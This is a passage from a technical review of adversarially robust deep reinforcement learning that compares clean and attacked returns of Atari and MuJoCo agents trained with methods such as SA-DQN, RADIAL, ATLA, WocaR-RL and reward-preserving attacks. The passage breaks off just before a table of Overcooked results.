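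These agents always took their most probable action. When they sampled actions according to their probabilities, both types did better on the full range of Coinrun and Jumper levels. The standard agents scored 7.99 and 5.84, compared with 7.14 and 5.52 for the robust ones. If each agent uses whichever method gives it the higher score, the robust agents score about 11% lower in Coinrun, 5% lower in Jumper and no lower in Fruitbot. The Jumper difference could be chance. Under PGD at 5/255, RADIAL kept its Fruitbot score at 25.81, while the standard agent's fell to 8.51.

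### Brightness, blur and rotation

An attack budget limits how much each pixel can change, but many ordinary changes to an image are larger than that and aim at nothing in particular. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that robust training makes Atari agents more sensitive to such changes. The study compares standard deep Q-networks with SA-DQN and RADIAL agents and measures the share of the score that each change destroys:

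$$I = \frac{\text{score without the change} - \text{score with the change}}{\text{score without the change} - \text{lowest possible score}}.$$

An impact of 0 means no loss and an impact of 1 means that the agent does as badly as possible. In BankHeist, the impacts were:

| Change to the image | Standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
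| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Slight change of perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures do not show that robust agents are more fragile. Nearly every agent failed completely, and the one clear exception, SA-DQN under blur, favours robust training. In Pong, blur was the only change under which the agents' results differed much, and it hurt the standard agent most. Korkmaz set each change to a strength that had already ruined standard agents' performance in an earlier test, so robust agents could hardly do worse.

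The evidence for the claim is a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of the image made the robust agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected the standard agent's. Robust agents also lost more performance than standard ones across wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression. Korkmaz's workshop paper *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* had already reported that robust agents were more sensitive to changes ranging from brightness to rotation.

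The brightness result is hard to reconcile with the PGD scores. If Korkmaz measured brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker with a budget of 3/255 could add 3 to every pixel. Against PGD at that budget, SA-DQN kept its full score in Pong and Freeway, 98% in BankHeist and 44% in RoadRunner. Either PGD failed to find a very simple attack, or Korkmaz's robust agents were more fragile than those of Oikarinen and colleagues. Either possibility is a reason to test robust agents with simple changes as well as optimised ones.

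#### Where the sensitivity moves

Robust training may shift an agent's weaknesses rather than just reduce them. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest change to a frame that would alter the action of a standard or SA-DQN agent in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. A Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones, showed that the changes for SA-DQN agents consisted more of broad, smooth patterns (low frequencies), while those for standard agents contained more fine detail. A uniform change in brightness is the smoothest possible pattern, which fits the later finding.

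All of these changes were smaller than 1/255, the limit within which SA-DQN was supposed to be safe. In RoadRunner, this does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, because they proved safety for fewer than half of the agent's actions in that game.

Korkmaz also set the pixels of a frame to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the agent's resulting choice was, according to its own value estimates. In RoadRunner, the standard agent was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen that it can't visit. The SA-DQN agent no longer had this weakness but was sensitive to a column of pixels elsewhere. In BankHeist, both agents were sensitive to similar areas. For the standard agent, these included the fuel gauge, where some sensitivity is useful because the agent loses a life if it runs out of fuel.

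#### Wrong values for the actions not taken

In another 2021 paper, Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents learn inaccurate and inconsistent values for actions other than the best one. SA-DQN's fixed margin is a plausible explanation. If two actions are really worth 2.0 and 1.9, the penalty pushes the estimates at least 1 apart, for example to 2.5 and 1.5. The agent still picks the right action, so its clean score doesn't fall, but it greatly overstates how much worse the other action is. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN's estimates with the rewards that followed in a game of Freeway and found them consistently too high. RADIAL's estimates were more accurate, as one would expect, because its margin shrinks with the difference in value.

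Such errors matter when something other than the agent uses the values. If a safety system blocks the preferred action, for instance, the agent needs values that rank the remaining actions correctly. A planner that weighs a small loss now against a gain later needs accurate differences between values. A test that only counts points in ordinary play would not detect these errors.

#### Does a loss under natural changes count as a cost?

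The comparison is the right kind, because it sets a robust agent against a standard one with no attacker present. It differs from a comparison of clean scores only in the test conditions, and which conditions count as ordinary depends on where the agent will work. An Atari emulator always draws its frames at the same brightness, so the weakness would never show in a normal game of BankHeist, but the light reaching a camera on a car or robot changes every day. In Lechner's driving simulator, most of the crashes that robust training caused happened in unfamiliar conditions, and an engineer would count those crashes as a loss of ordinary performance.

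The two losses may still need different remedies. RADIAL brought the clean loss in Atari close to zero by improving the penalty, but its budget does not cover rotation or large changes in brightness. Training on frames with varied brightness might fix that weakness while keeping protection against small attacks. Standard agents also need a remedy, since shifting the picture by a single pixel ruined their performance in BankHeist.

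## Simulated walking robots: clean and attacked returns under stronger tests

A walking robot observes a short list of joint angles and speeds, so a small change is more likely than in Atari to make one state look like another. This suggests that robustness should reduce clean return more than it does in Atari. The measured losses range from nothing to about half, and on one robot the loss was 49% with one training method and 13% with another.

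The usual test tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single hopping leg, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. The agent observes 11 numbers in Hopper, 17 in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 111 in Ant. At each step it chooses how hard to drive each joint and earns a reward that depends mainly on forward speed. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, but a fall ends it early in Hopper and Walker2d, though not in HalfCheetah. A robot that runs backwards can finish with a negative return.

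The software divides each reading by its standard deviation, and the attack budget applies to the rescaled numbers. The usual budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. In HalfCheetah, an attacker can therefore shift every reading by up to 15% of its standard deviation at every step.

### Training against a learned attacker

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues made the attacker a reinforcement learning agent too. It observes the robot's true state and proposes a change to each reading, which the software trims to fit the budget. The robot then acts on the altered readings, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the robot's. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's network, but it does need to play against the robot many times.

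These attackers were much stronger than earlier ones. A plain PPO agent on HalfCheetah earned 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 under random noise within the same budget. The strongest earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, estimates the value of the agent's actions and alters the readings so that the agent picks a bad one. It cut the return to 489, so the robot made little progress. The learned attacker cut it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

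Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses such an attacker during training. The robot plays about 2,000 steps against the current attacker and updates its policy. Then the attacker plays against the new policy and updates its own, and the cycle repeats. The robot therefore trains entirely under attack. In the 2020 experiments, attacking only half the steps had ruined a Hopper agent. ATLA agents did learn, but they typically needed more training steps, and Zhang and colleagues sometimes had to give them a larger bonus for random exploration.

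Some of the agents also had an LSTM, a network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The table gives each agent's clean return, followed by its lowest average return under six types of attack, which included hundreds of learned attackers. Zhang and colleagues trained every agent 21 times and reported the run with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
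|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with an older, weaker attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| PPO with the robustness regulariser | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Plain PPO, memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
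| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, memory and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Training against the older attack had much the same result as training Atari agents on attacked frames. It reduced the clean return by between 9% and 39%, and on Hopper and Walker2d the agent did worse under attack than one trained with plain PPO.

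The regulariser penalises a policy whose actions change when its observation changes slightly. It cut the clean return by 49% on HalfCheetah and 25% on Ant, made no difference on Walker2d, and raised it by 17% on Hopper. The Hopper agent's return varied by only 2 points between episodes, compared with more than 500 for plain PPO, probably because the plain agent fell over in some episodes and the regularised one did not. But a heavier penalty lowered the Hopper agent's clean return to 1,436, less than half that of plain PPO.

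Combining ATLA, memory and the regulariser gave the best protection on all four robots. Its clean return was 4% higher than plain PPO's on Hopper, but 14% lower on Walker2d, 13% lower on HalfCheetah and 6% lower on Ant. Memory alone did not protect an agent. On HalfCheetah, the plain agent with memory had the lowest attacked return of all.

#### Unequal training time

The ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, while the plain agents trained for 2 million. Zhang and colleagues say longer training might slightly improve an agent's clean return but would not help it against strong attacks. The comparison may therefore understate how much adversarial training lowers clean returns.

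On Ant, both kinds of agent trained for 10 million steps, so its 6% loss is the fairest of the four comparisons. For the other robots, Zhang and colleagues also tested the combined agent at several points during training. After 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, its clean return was 5,567, about the same as the plain agent with memory. The loss was 22% instead of 13% when compared with the plain agent without memory, which is the better standard agent. An agent stopped partway is not quite the same as one whose whole training was planned for 2 million steps. On Hopper, the clean return was 3,440 after 1 million steps, 1,161 after 2 million and 3,013 after 3 million, so the measured loss there depends heavily on when training stops.

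### Training against pushes

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, an opponent pushes the robot, for example on both of Walker2d's feet or on HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. The robot and opponent each had a network with two layers of 64 units. The standard agents trained for the same number of rounds as the robust agents, 500 on most tasks, but the robust agents earned more on average even when no opponent pushed them.

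Later results were less favourable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) compares RARL and several improved versions with SAC, a newer standard method, on 15 MuJoCo problems. The RARL methods coped better than SAC with changed conditions but performed worse in normal ones, because the pushes were disruptive enough to hinder learning. In a maze where the opponent controlled the wind, a four-legged RARL robot settled on a poor policy and never solved the task.

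The baseline may explain part of the difference, since Pinto and colleagues built their agents on TRPO, an older method than SAC. Chance may explain another part, because RARL is unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work that found RARL can have trouble converging even on simple linear systems with quadratic costs, which engineers have long known how to control. The 2017 gain shows that training against an opponent can improve ordinary performance, but it doesn't do so reliably.

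### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues took another approach in 2022 with WocaR-RL, which never attacks the robot during training. Instead, a second network estimates what each action is worth if an attacker interferes from then on. As Andam and colleagues write it, this worst-case value satisfies

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', a')\Big],$$

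where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state by altering the observation. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value as well as a high ordinary value.

Suppose a robot can take a long or short stride, each earning an immediate reward of 1. After the long stride, the best next action is worth 100, but an attacker could make the robot take one worth 20. After the short stride, these values are 80 and 70. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the long stride has the higher ordinary value (100 against 80.2), but the short stride has the higher worst-case value (70.3 against 20.8). A robot that gives enough weight to the worst case takes shorter strides, giving up some speed for safety.

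This addresses a weakness in what the policy chooses, but not necessarily a weakness in the network that makes the choice. The network may pick the short stride at the true observation and still pick something else at an altered one. Andam and colleagues proved a bound that separates the two parts:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big] + K\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi, \pi^{\text{wc}})\big].$$

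Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ is its return under the worst attack, and $K$ is a large constant. $A_{\text{wc}}$ measures how much an action's worst-case value exceeds the average under attack. WocaR-RL reduces the first term but does not, on its own, limit the second, which is the change in action probabilities that the regulariser penalises.

### Eight methods and 2,328 attackers

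Andam and colleagues compared eight robust methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, training each with the same network for 2 million steps. Three are WocaR-RL, RADIAL and the regulariser alone. The PPO version of RADIAL calculates how far an attack could lower the probability of good actions and raise that of bad ones, then trains the policy on those pessimistic probabilities. Two more methods add the regulariser to WocaR-RL and to RADIAL. The last three, called RaC for "robustness as a constraint", adjust the penalty's weight during training.

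Each agent then faced 2,328 attackers on each task (776 settings, each run with three random seeds), while earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The attackers came from three families: Robust Sarsa, the learned attacker from the ATLA study, and PA-AD. PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), learns which way to push the agent's action and then computes an observation that does so. Using PA-AD in place of ATLA's own attacker during training generally made agents more robust and saved computation. Testing with several families matters because the most damaging one differed between agents. On HalfCheetah, for example, RaC-Radial's return was 4,681 against Robust Sarsa but 3,728 against the attacker from the ATLA study.

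The attacks took far more computation than training. A RaC-SA agent trained in about 2.5 hours, but testing one method on one task took 1,382 processor-hours.

The table gives the clean return, followed by the average return under the most damaging of the three families:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with regulariser | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
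| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with regulariser | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| Regulariser alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |

On HalfCheetah, adding the regulariser to WocaR-RL lowers the clean return by 16%, from 5,666 to 4,786, and raises the worst attacked return from −89 to 4,397. The more robust agent would have the higher average return if attackers interfered in at least one episode in six. RaC-Mono, a relative of WocaR-RL with an adjustable penalty, gives slightly better protection and loses only 6% of the clean return, so most of the 16% loss was avoidable.

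On Walker2d, RaC-Radial beats RADIAL on both measures, with a clean return of 5,585 against 3,114 and an attacked return of 4,644 against 543. Robustness can't explain RADIAL's low clean return, because the agent was hardly robust. The regulariser alone produces an agent with a high clean return but an attacked return of only 401. RaC-SA keeps 94% of that agent's clean return and raises the attacked return to 3,866.

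Hopper is the hardest case. RaC-Radial is the most robust method, but its clean return is 26% below the best in the column, and it loses 43% of that return under attack. Compared with the regulariser alone, its return is 938 points lower when clean and 359 points higher under attack, so its average return is higher only if more than about 72% of episodes are attacked. Its clean return also varied by 692 points between episodes, compared with 5 for the regulariser alone, so it may sometimes fall even without an attack. Hopper may be hard partly because a fall ends the episode. Walker2d episodes also end with a fall, but the attack budget there is a third smaller.

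All these results are for selected agents. Andam and colleagues searched over many training settings, kept the agents with good clean returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and reported the one that did best in the full test. A typical training run would probably produce a worse agent.

#### How the penalty weight changes

With a fixed penalty weight, an engineer has to guess in advance how much robustness to ask for. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial start from a limit on how much return an attack may cost:

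$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated loss, for example 20%. Nobody can measure the true worst case during training, so the trainer replaces the left-hand side with an upper bound $C(\pi)$. After each batch of experience, the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes according to

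$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \nu\,\big[C(\pi) - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|\big]\big\},$$

where $\nu$ is a small step size. Suppose the current return is 500, so that a tolerance of 20% allows a loss of 100. If $C$ is 140 and $\nu$ is 0.001, the weight rises by 0.04. If $C$ later drops to 70, the weight falls by 0.03, and the agent can concentrate on speed again. RaC-Mono uses a different limit, which is that the worst-case return must not fall from one update to the next.

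The trainer rescales the two gradients to equal size before applying $\lambda$, so that the large constants in these bounds don't overwhelm the reward. With a weight of 0.5, the robustness gradient then counts half as much as the reward gradient. Andam and colleagues also capped the weight at a value between 0.05 and 1, which they chose by search. Because the bound overstates the true gap, the policy may be unable to meet the limit for much of training. The weight would then rise to the cap, so it would depend more on the search and less on automatic adjustment than the method suggests.

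A stricter limit doesn't always make an agent more robust. With a tolerance of 10%, RaC-Radial earned 888 on HalfCheetah under Robust Sarsa attacks, compared with 4,680 at 20% and 3,769 at 50%. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that requiring too large a safety margin ruined the policy in Atari games.

#### No ordinary agent in the table

All eight methods are robust, and Andam and colleagues list no plain PPO agent. Readers can therefore compare ordinary performance among the robust methods, but not between robust and ordinary training.

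The plain PPO agents from the ATLA study could serve as a baseline, since they also trained for 2 million steps on these three robots. Plain PPO scored 7,117 on HalfCheetah. The best clean return in the newer table is 17% lower, and that of RaC-SA, the most robust method, is 30% lower. The most robust agent's clean return is 17% below plain PPO's on Hopper and 25% above it on Walker2d.

The two studies don't match well enough for a precise comparison, however. Both tested PPO with the regulariser, and their results for it differ widely:

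| PPO with the regulariser | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA study, 2021 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 |
| RaC study, 2026 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |

On Walker2d the 2026 agent walks much faster than Zhang and colleagues' agent but has almost no protection against attacks. Both were trained with the same method, and the way the researchers chose their agents probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues picked the penalty weight that gave the highest return under attack, while Andam and colleagues first screened for high clean returns.

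### Changed physics and a wider set of tasks

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking robots, robot arms, mazes and driving games. Most of the tests changed the physics, such as gravity, body shape or motor power, and only a few involved a deliberate attacker. A score of 100 matches a reference policy, such as an expert, and on most tasks a score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random.

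Robust algorithms led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. For the walking robots, the mildest changes altered one physical property by 10%, and the most severe altered it by 40%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents in the unchanged environments, but these averages cover only the changed ones, so they don't directly show how much robust training lowers performance in normal conditions. A large loss is implausible, because agents ruined by robust training would hardly lead by 10 points with gravity 10% stronger or weaker than usual. A small loss would still be compatible with these results.

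Part of the lead comes from the makeup of the groups, which mix agents that learn by acting with agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Many of the robust methods also build on strong standard ones. When Chen and colleagues compared each robust method with the standard method it was built on, the average gain was 5.5 points for methods that change how an agent learns by acting and 6.6 points for methods that change the environment it trains in. For methods that learn from recordings, average gains ranged from about zero to 3.8 points.

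Training time was unequal here too. ATLA and its version with memory and the regulariser trained for about 5 million steps, and plain PPO for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept the original settings so that their comparison would match the one in the ATLA study, but this repeats the unfairness. Two of the three methods behind the 5.5-point gain had the extra training. In their training curves, PPO was still improving meaningfully between 1 and 2 million steps, so it might have improved further with 5 million.

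The 6.6-point gain doesn't have this problem, because the two methods behind it, a PPO version of RARL and domain randomisation with SAC, both trained for as many steps as the standard agents they are compared with. But domain randomisation trains agents on walking robots whose gravity, body shape and motor power vary by up to 10%, the same range as the mildest tests, so some of its advantage comes from practice on the test conditions.

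Measuring only return can also miss a loss. In a separate test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer under changed friction, mass and delay. Two methods each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. With domain randomisation, the arm exceeded its allowance for pushing joints to their limits in every episode, while with a method designed for safety it stayed within the allowance in 84% of them.

### Does robust training ruin these agents?

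Some robust training clearly lowers the clean return. Training against weak attacks made agents perform worse without protecting them, and the regulariser halved the clean return on HalfCheetah. But later methods recovered most of that loss on the same robot and protected it better, so the loss came largely from the training method. On Ant, where plain and robust agents trained for equally long, the most protective method lowered the clean return by 6% and raised the worst attacked return from −872 to 3,765.

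HalfCheetah is still the best evidence that robustness substantially lowers ordinary performance. None of the robust agents in the ATLA and RaC studies matches plain PPO's clean return of 7,117. The closest earned 6,157, after two and a half times as many training steps. The loss on this robot is therefore probably at least 13%, and it might be larger if plain PPO were given the same training time and the same search for good settings.

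Plain PPO is a modest baseline. The expert that Chen and colleagues use as their reference earns 12,135 on HalfCheetah, though in an older version of the task. On their scale, the plain agent would score about 60 and RaC-Radial about 50. Ordinary performance on this robot therefore seems to depend more on the learning algorithm and the length of training than on whether the training was robust.

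## Adjusting the attack during training: between a hopeless task and a useless lesson

Most of the training methods described so far fix the attack budget in advance and use it in every state. If the attack is too strong, an agent may never earn a reward and so has nothing to learn from. If it is too weak, the agent learns little about resisting attacks. Several researchers have therefore varied the attack during training, and some of their agents lose little or no ordinary performance.

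### Why one strength does not suit every state

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. An attacker can hide almost everything from an agent on open ground, and the agent can still recover from its mistakes, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains.

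Suppose an agent must cross a bridge 15 steps long, where a single wrong step is fatal. If a weak attack causes a wrong step 2% of the time, the agent gets across in 74% of its attempts. If a strong attack causes one 30% of the time, it gets across in only 0.5%. The weak attack is a reasonable challenge on the bridge, while the strong one makes the task hopeless. On open ground, where a wrong step only delays the agent briefly, the weak attack gives it little reason to change, but it would learn something from the strong one.

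What the agent should learn also depends on whether it has another route. A robust agent should take a detour that is only slightly longer, and strong attacks near the bridge encourage it to do so. If the bridge is the only way, the attack there has to stay weak enough for the agent to cross.

### The α condition

Schott and colleagues limit the attack by how much reward it leaves within reach. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

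$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the action's value with no attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ its value under the worst attack within the budget, and $Q_{\text{attack}}$ its value under the attack in question. Each value assumes the agent plays as well as possible under those conditions. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ it must still be worth at least 68 under the attack in question. Setting $\alpha = 0$ allows any attack within the budget, while $\alpha = 1$ allows only attacks that don't lower the action's value for a well-adapted agent.

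A permitted attack can still ruin the agent's current policy. The condition only requires that some policy could cope with it.

The choice of α also affects how much ordinary performance the agent gives up for safety. Suppose the agent can choose between the bridge and a detour with these values:

| Route | No attack | Worst attack | Minimum with α = 0.6 | Minimum with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
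| Bridge | 100 | 10 | 64 | 91 |
| Detour | 90 | 60 | 78 | 87 |

If the attacker pushes each value down to its minimum, an agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ takes the detour, which lowers its clean return by 10. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it takes the bridge and keeps its full clean return. Schott and colleagues prove that the agent's preference switches roughly when the gain under the worst attack exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss without an attack. Here the gain is 50 and the loss is 10, so the switch happens at $\alpha = 5/6$.

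If the worst attack reduces every action to the same value, the ranking of the actions never changes, and the best clean policy is still the best under the permitted attacks. The agent can then learn to recover from disturbances without changing its route, but has no incentive to avoid risky routes.

An attack without this limit can make an agent too cautious to do its task. In a grid with one goal worth +1 and several traps worth −1, Schott and colleagues computed the best policy against an attacker who could interfere with the agent's movements. That policy avoided the path to the goal, whereas a policy computed with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal.

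### How the algorithm picks a strength

Nobody can compute these values exactly for a large task, so the algorithm estimates them with two networks. Both predict the return of a slightly older copy of the agent. The static network $Q_c(s,\eta)$ predicts the return if every attack from now on has the same strength $\eta$. Its predictions at strength 0 and at the maximum strength $\eta_B$ are the estimates of the clean and worst values. The dynamic network $Q_\alpha(s,\eta)$ predicts the return if only the next attack has strength $\eta$ and later ones follow the α rule.

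For an observation attack, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The trainer computes the required value, $(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,\eta_B) + \alpha\,Q_c(s,0)$.
2. The trainer tries 40 strengths, starting at $\eta_B$ and shrinking by a quarter each time, and finds the largest one, $\eta^*$, at which $Q_\alpha(s,\eta)$ still meets the requirement.
3. The trainer draws the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution that gives a value below $\eta^*$ 99% of the time.
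4. The attack shifts the observation by that amount, in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the agent's action.
5. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the trainer stores the result.

After each round of steps, the agent learns from the stored results, the trainer updates both networks, and the older copy moves a little towards the current agent. In a place like the bridge, $\eta^*$ should be small, because even a mild attack sharply lowers the predicted return.

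The estimates weaken the guarantee, however, because the α condition concerns the reward the best possible policy could earn, while the networks predict the reward a recent copy of the agent earns. The algorithm may therefore treat an attack as too strong only because the agent has not yet learned to handle it.

### Fixed, random and reward-preserving strengths

Schott and colleagues tested the algorithm on HalfCheetah. They trained an agent with SAC for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million steps under observation attacks. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well against attacks of that strength, but much less well against weaker or stronger ones. Drawing each attack's strength uniformly between zero and a maximum protected agents against a wider range of strengths.

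Reward-preserving training with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still. In the main comparison, its agents earned more reward than those trained with random attack strengths, both without an attack and at every strength tested. In tests with other kinds of attack, some agents trained at fixed or random strengths slightly outperformed the reward-preserving agents at particular strengths, but did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

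This ranking shows which kind of retraining is best, but not how much clean return the agents lose through retraining. Measuring that loss requires comparing them with the original agent after another 30 million steps of ordinary training.

The advantage may also be due to training mostly on weak attacks, which could preserve clean return even without adjusting the attack to the state. The exponential distribution gives mostly weak attacks, averaging only 22% of $\eta^*$. With a maximum of 0.3, the average is at most 0.065, compared with 0.15 for uniform draws. Separating the two effects would require agents trained on strengths drawn from the same kind of distribution without regard to the state.

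HalfCheetah is also an odd environment for testing an idea about narrow bridges, because a fall doesn't end the episode. The evidence would be stronger if the method also worked on Hopper or Walker2d, where a fall does end it.

### Rising budgets and the attacker's share of the experience

A simpler approach is to start with weak attacks and strengthen them during training. Wu and Vorobeychik proposed an adversarial curriculum in 2022, and RADIAL raised its attack budget gradually in the Atari experiments. Schott and colleagues describe other methods that penalise the attacker for large changes, or that strengthen it when the agent is doing well and weaken it when training becomes unstable. The RaC methods also adjust their penalty weights automatically during training. But all of these methods respond to the agent's overall progress and don't single out the states in which an attack would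 make the task hopeless.

Another option is to attack only part of the agent's experience. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, tested this with SAC, which learns from a memory of past steps. Training a separate attacker, as ATLA does, takes many additional steps in the simulator. They avoid this by deriving the attack from the agent's own value estimates. In state $s$, the attacker shows the observation $\hat s$ with probability

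$$\nu(\hat s|s) \propto p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat s)/\tau\big),$$

where $p$ is uniform over the permitted observations and $V(s,\hat s)$ is the estimated value of being in $s$ while seeing $\hat s$. The constant $\tau$ sets how harsh the attack is. If one observation leaves the agent with a value of 10 and another with a value of 2, the attacker shows the worse one 2.7 times as often when $\tau = 8$, and about 3,000 times as often when $\tau = 1$.

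The trainer assumes this attacker in every update, but the share of experience that the agent collects under attack is set separately. The table shows how that share affects agents trained on HalfCheetah for one million steps. The last column gives each agent's average return under the most damaging of eight types of attack.

| Training | Share of experience under attack | Clean return | Worst attacked return |
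|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 0% | 10,985 | −51 |
| Robust | 0% | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| Robust | 50% | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| Robust | 100% | 6,100 | 3,329 |

Raising the share from zero to half lowers the clean return by about 1,300 and raises the worst attacked return by about 1,370. Raising it from half to all lowers the clean return by another 1,680 but raises the worst attacked return by only 670. Going from half to all is therefore worthwhile only if attackers interfere in more than about 72% of episodes.

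These results suggest that robustness costs more on HalfCheetah than the comparison with plain PPO implied. Here the standard agent is much better and trained for just as long, and the robust agents in the table lose between 17% and 44% of its clean return. Nakanishi and colleagues' most robust agent on this robot, also trained with the regulariser, earned 6,027 without an attack, 45% less than the standard agent, and 4,647 under the worst attack.

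On Hopper and Ant, the most robust of the paper's own methods earned a slightly higher clean return than standard SAC, and on Walker2d it lost at most 5%. A large loss therefore seems specific to HalfCheetah, perhaps because a standard agent there can use a fast but precarious gait that depends on accurate readings.

The best share of experience to collect under attack also depends on the task. On Ant, an agent that collected half its experience under attack had a higher clean return than one that collected none under attack (6,719 versus 6,062), and a higher worst attacked return (2,757 versus 40). But when the agent collected all its experience under attack, training broke down, which Nakanishi and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism.

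Pessimism can also ruin an agent when it is applied to only one part of the update. In another Ant experiment, the trainer assumed an attacker when estimating values but not when improving the policy, and one version's clean return fell from 6,251 to 3. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that the value estimates kept falling because they were based on attacks that the policy never learned to handle. The critic in the robot-arm experiments tolerated altered images, perhaps because those changes were random and therefore much milder.

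### Preparing the agent before the attack

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tried to make the task less hopeless by preparing the agent first. They used Overcooked, a game in which two characters, here controlled by one agent, make and serve soup. Their attack makes up to three changes to the kitchen before the game starts, such as placing an onion or a dish on a counter. These changes would hardly bother a person, but they cut some agents' scores almost to zero, so Wang and Liu expected simple adversarial retraining to fail.

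Their method starts with supervised learning. They record 20 games played by the original agent, add the extra objects to the recorded states, and train a new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ to imitate the original policy $\pi$ in both versions of each state:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{soft}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

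Here $\hat s$ is the state with the extra objects, and $\pi_{\text{soft}}$ is the original policy with its action probabilities made more even, so that the new agent doesn't learn to ignore the objects completely. Two other terms keep the value estimates close to the original ones. The agent then returns to reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, starting from the ordinary kitchen and ten altered ones.

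The table shows average scores over the six kitchen layouts in the study:

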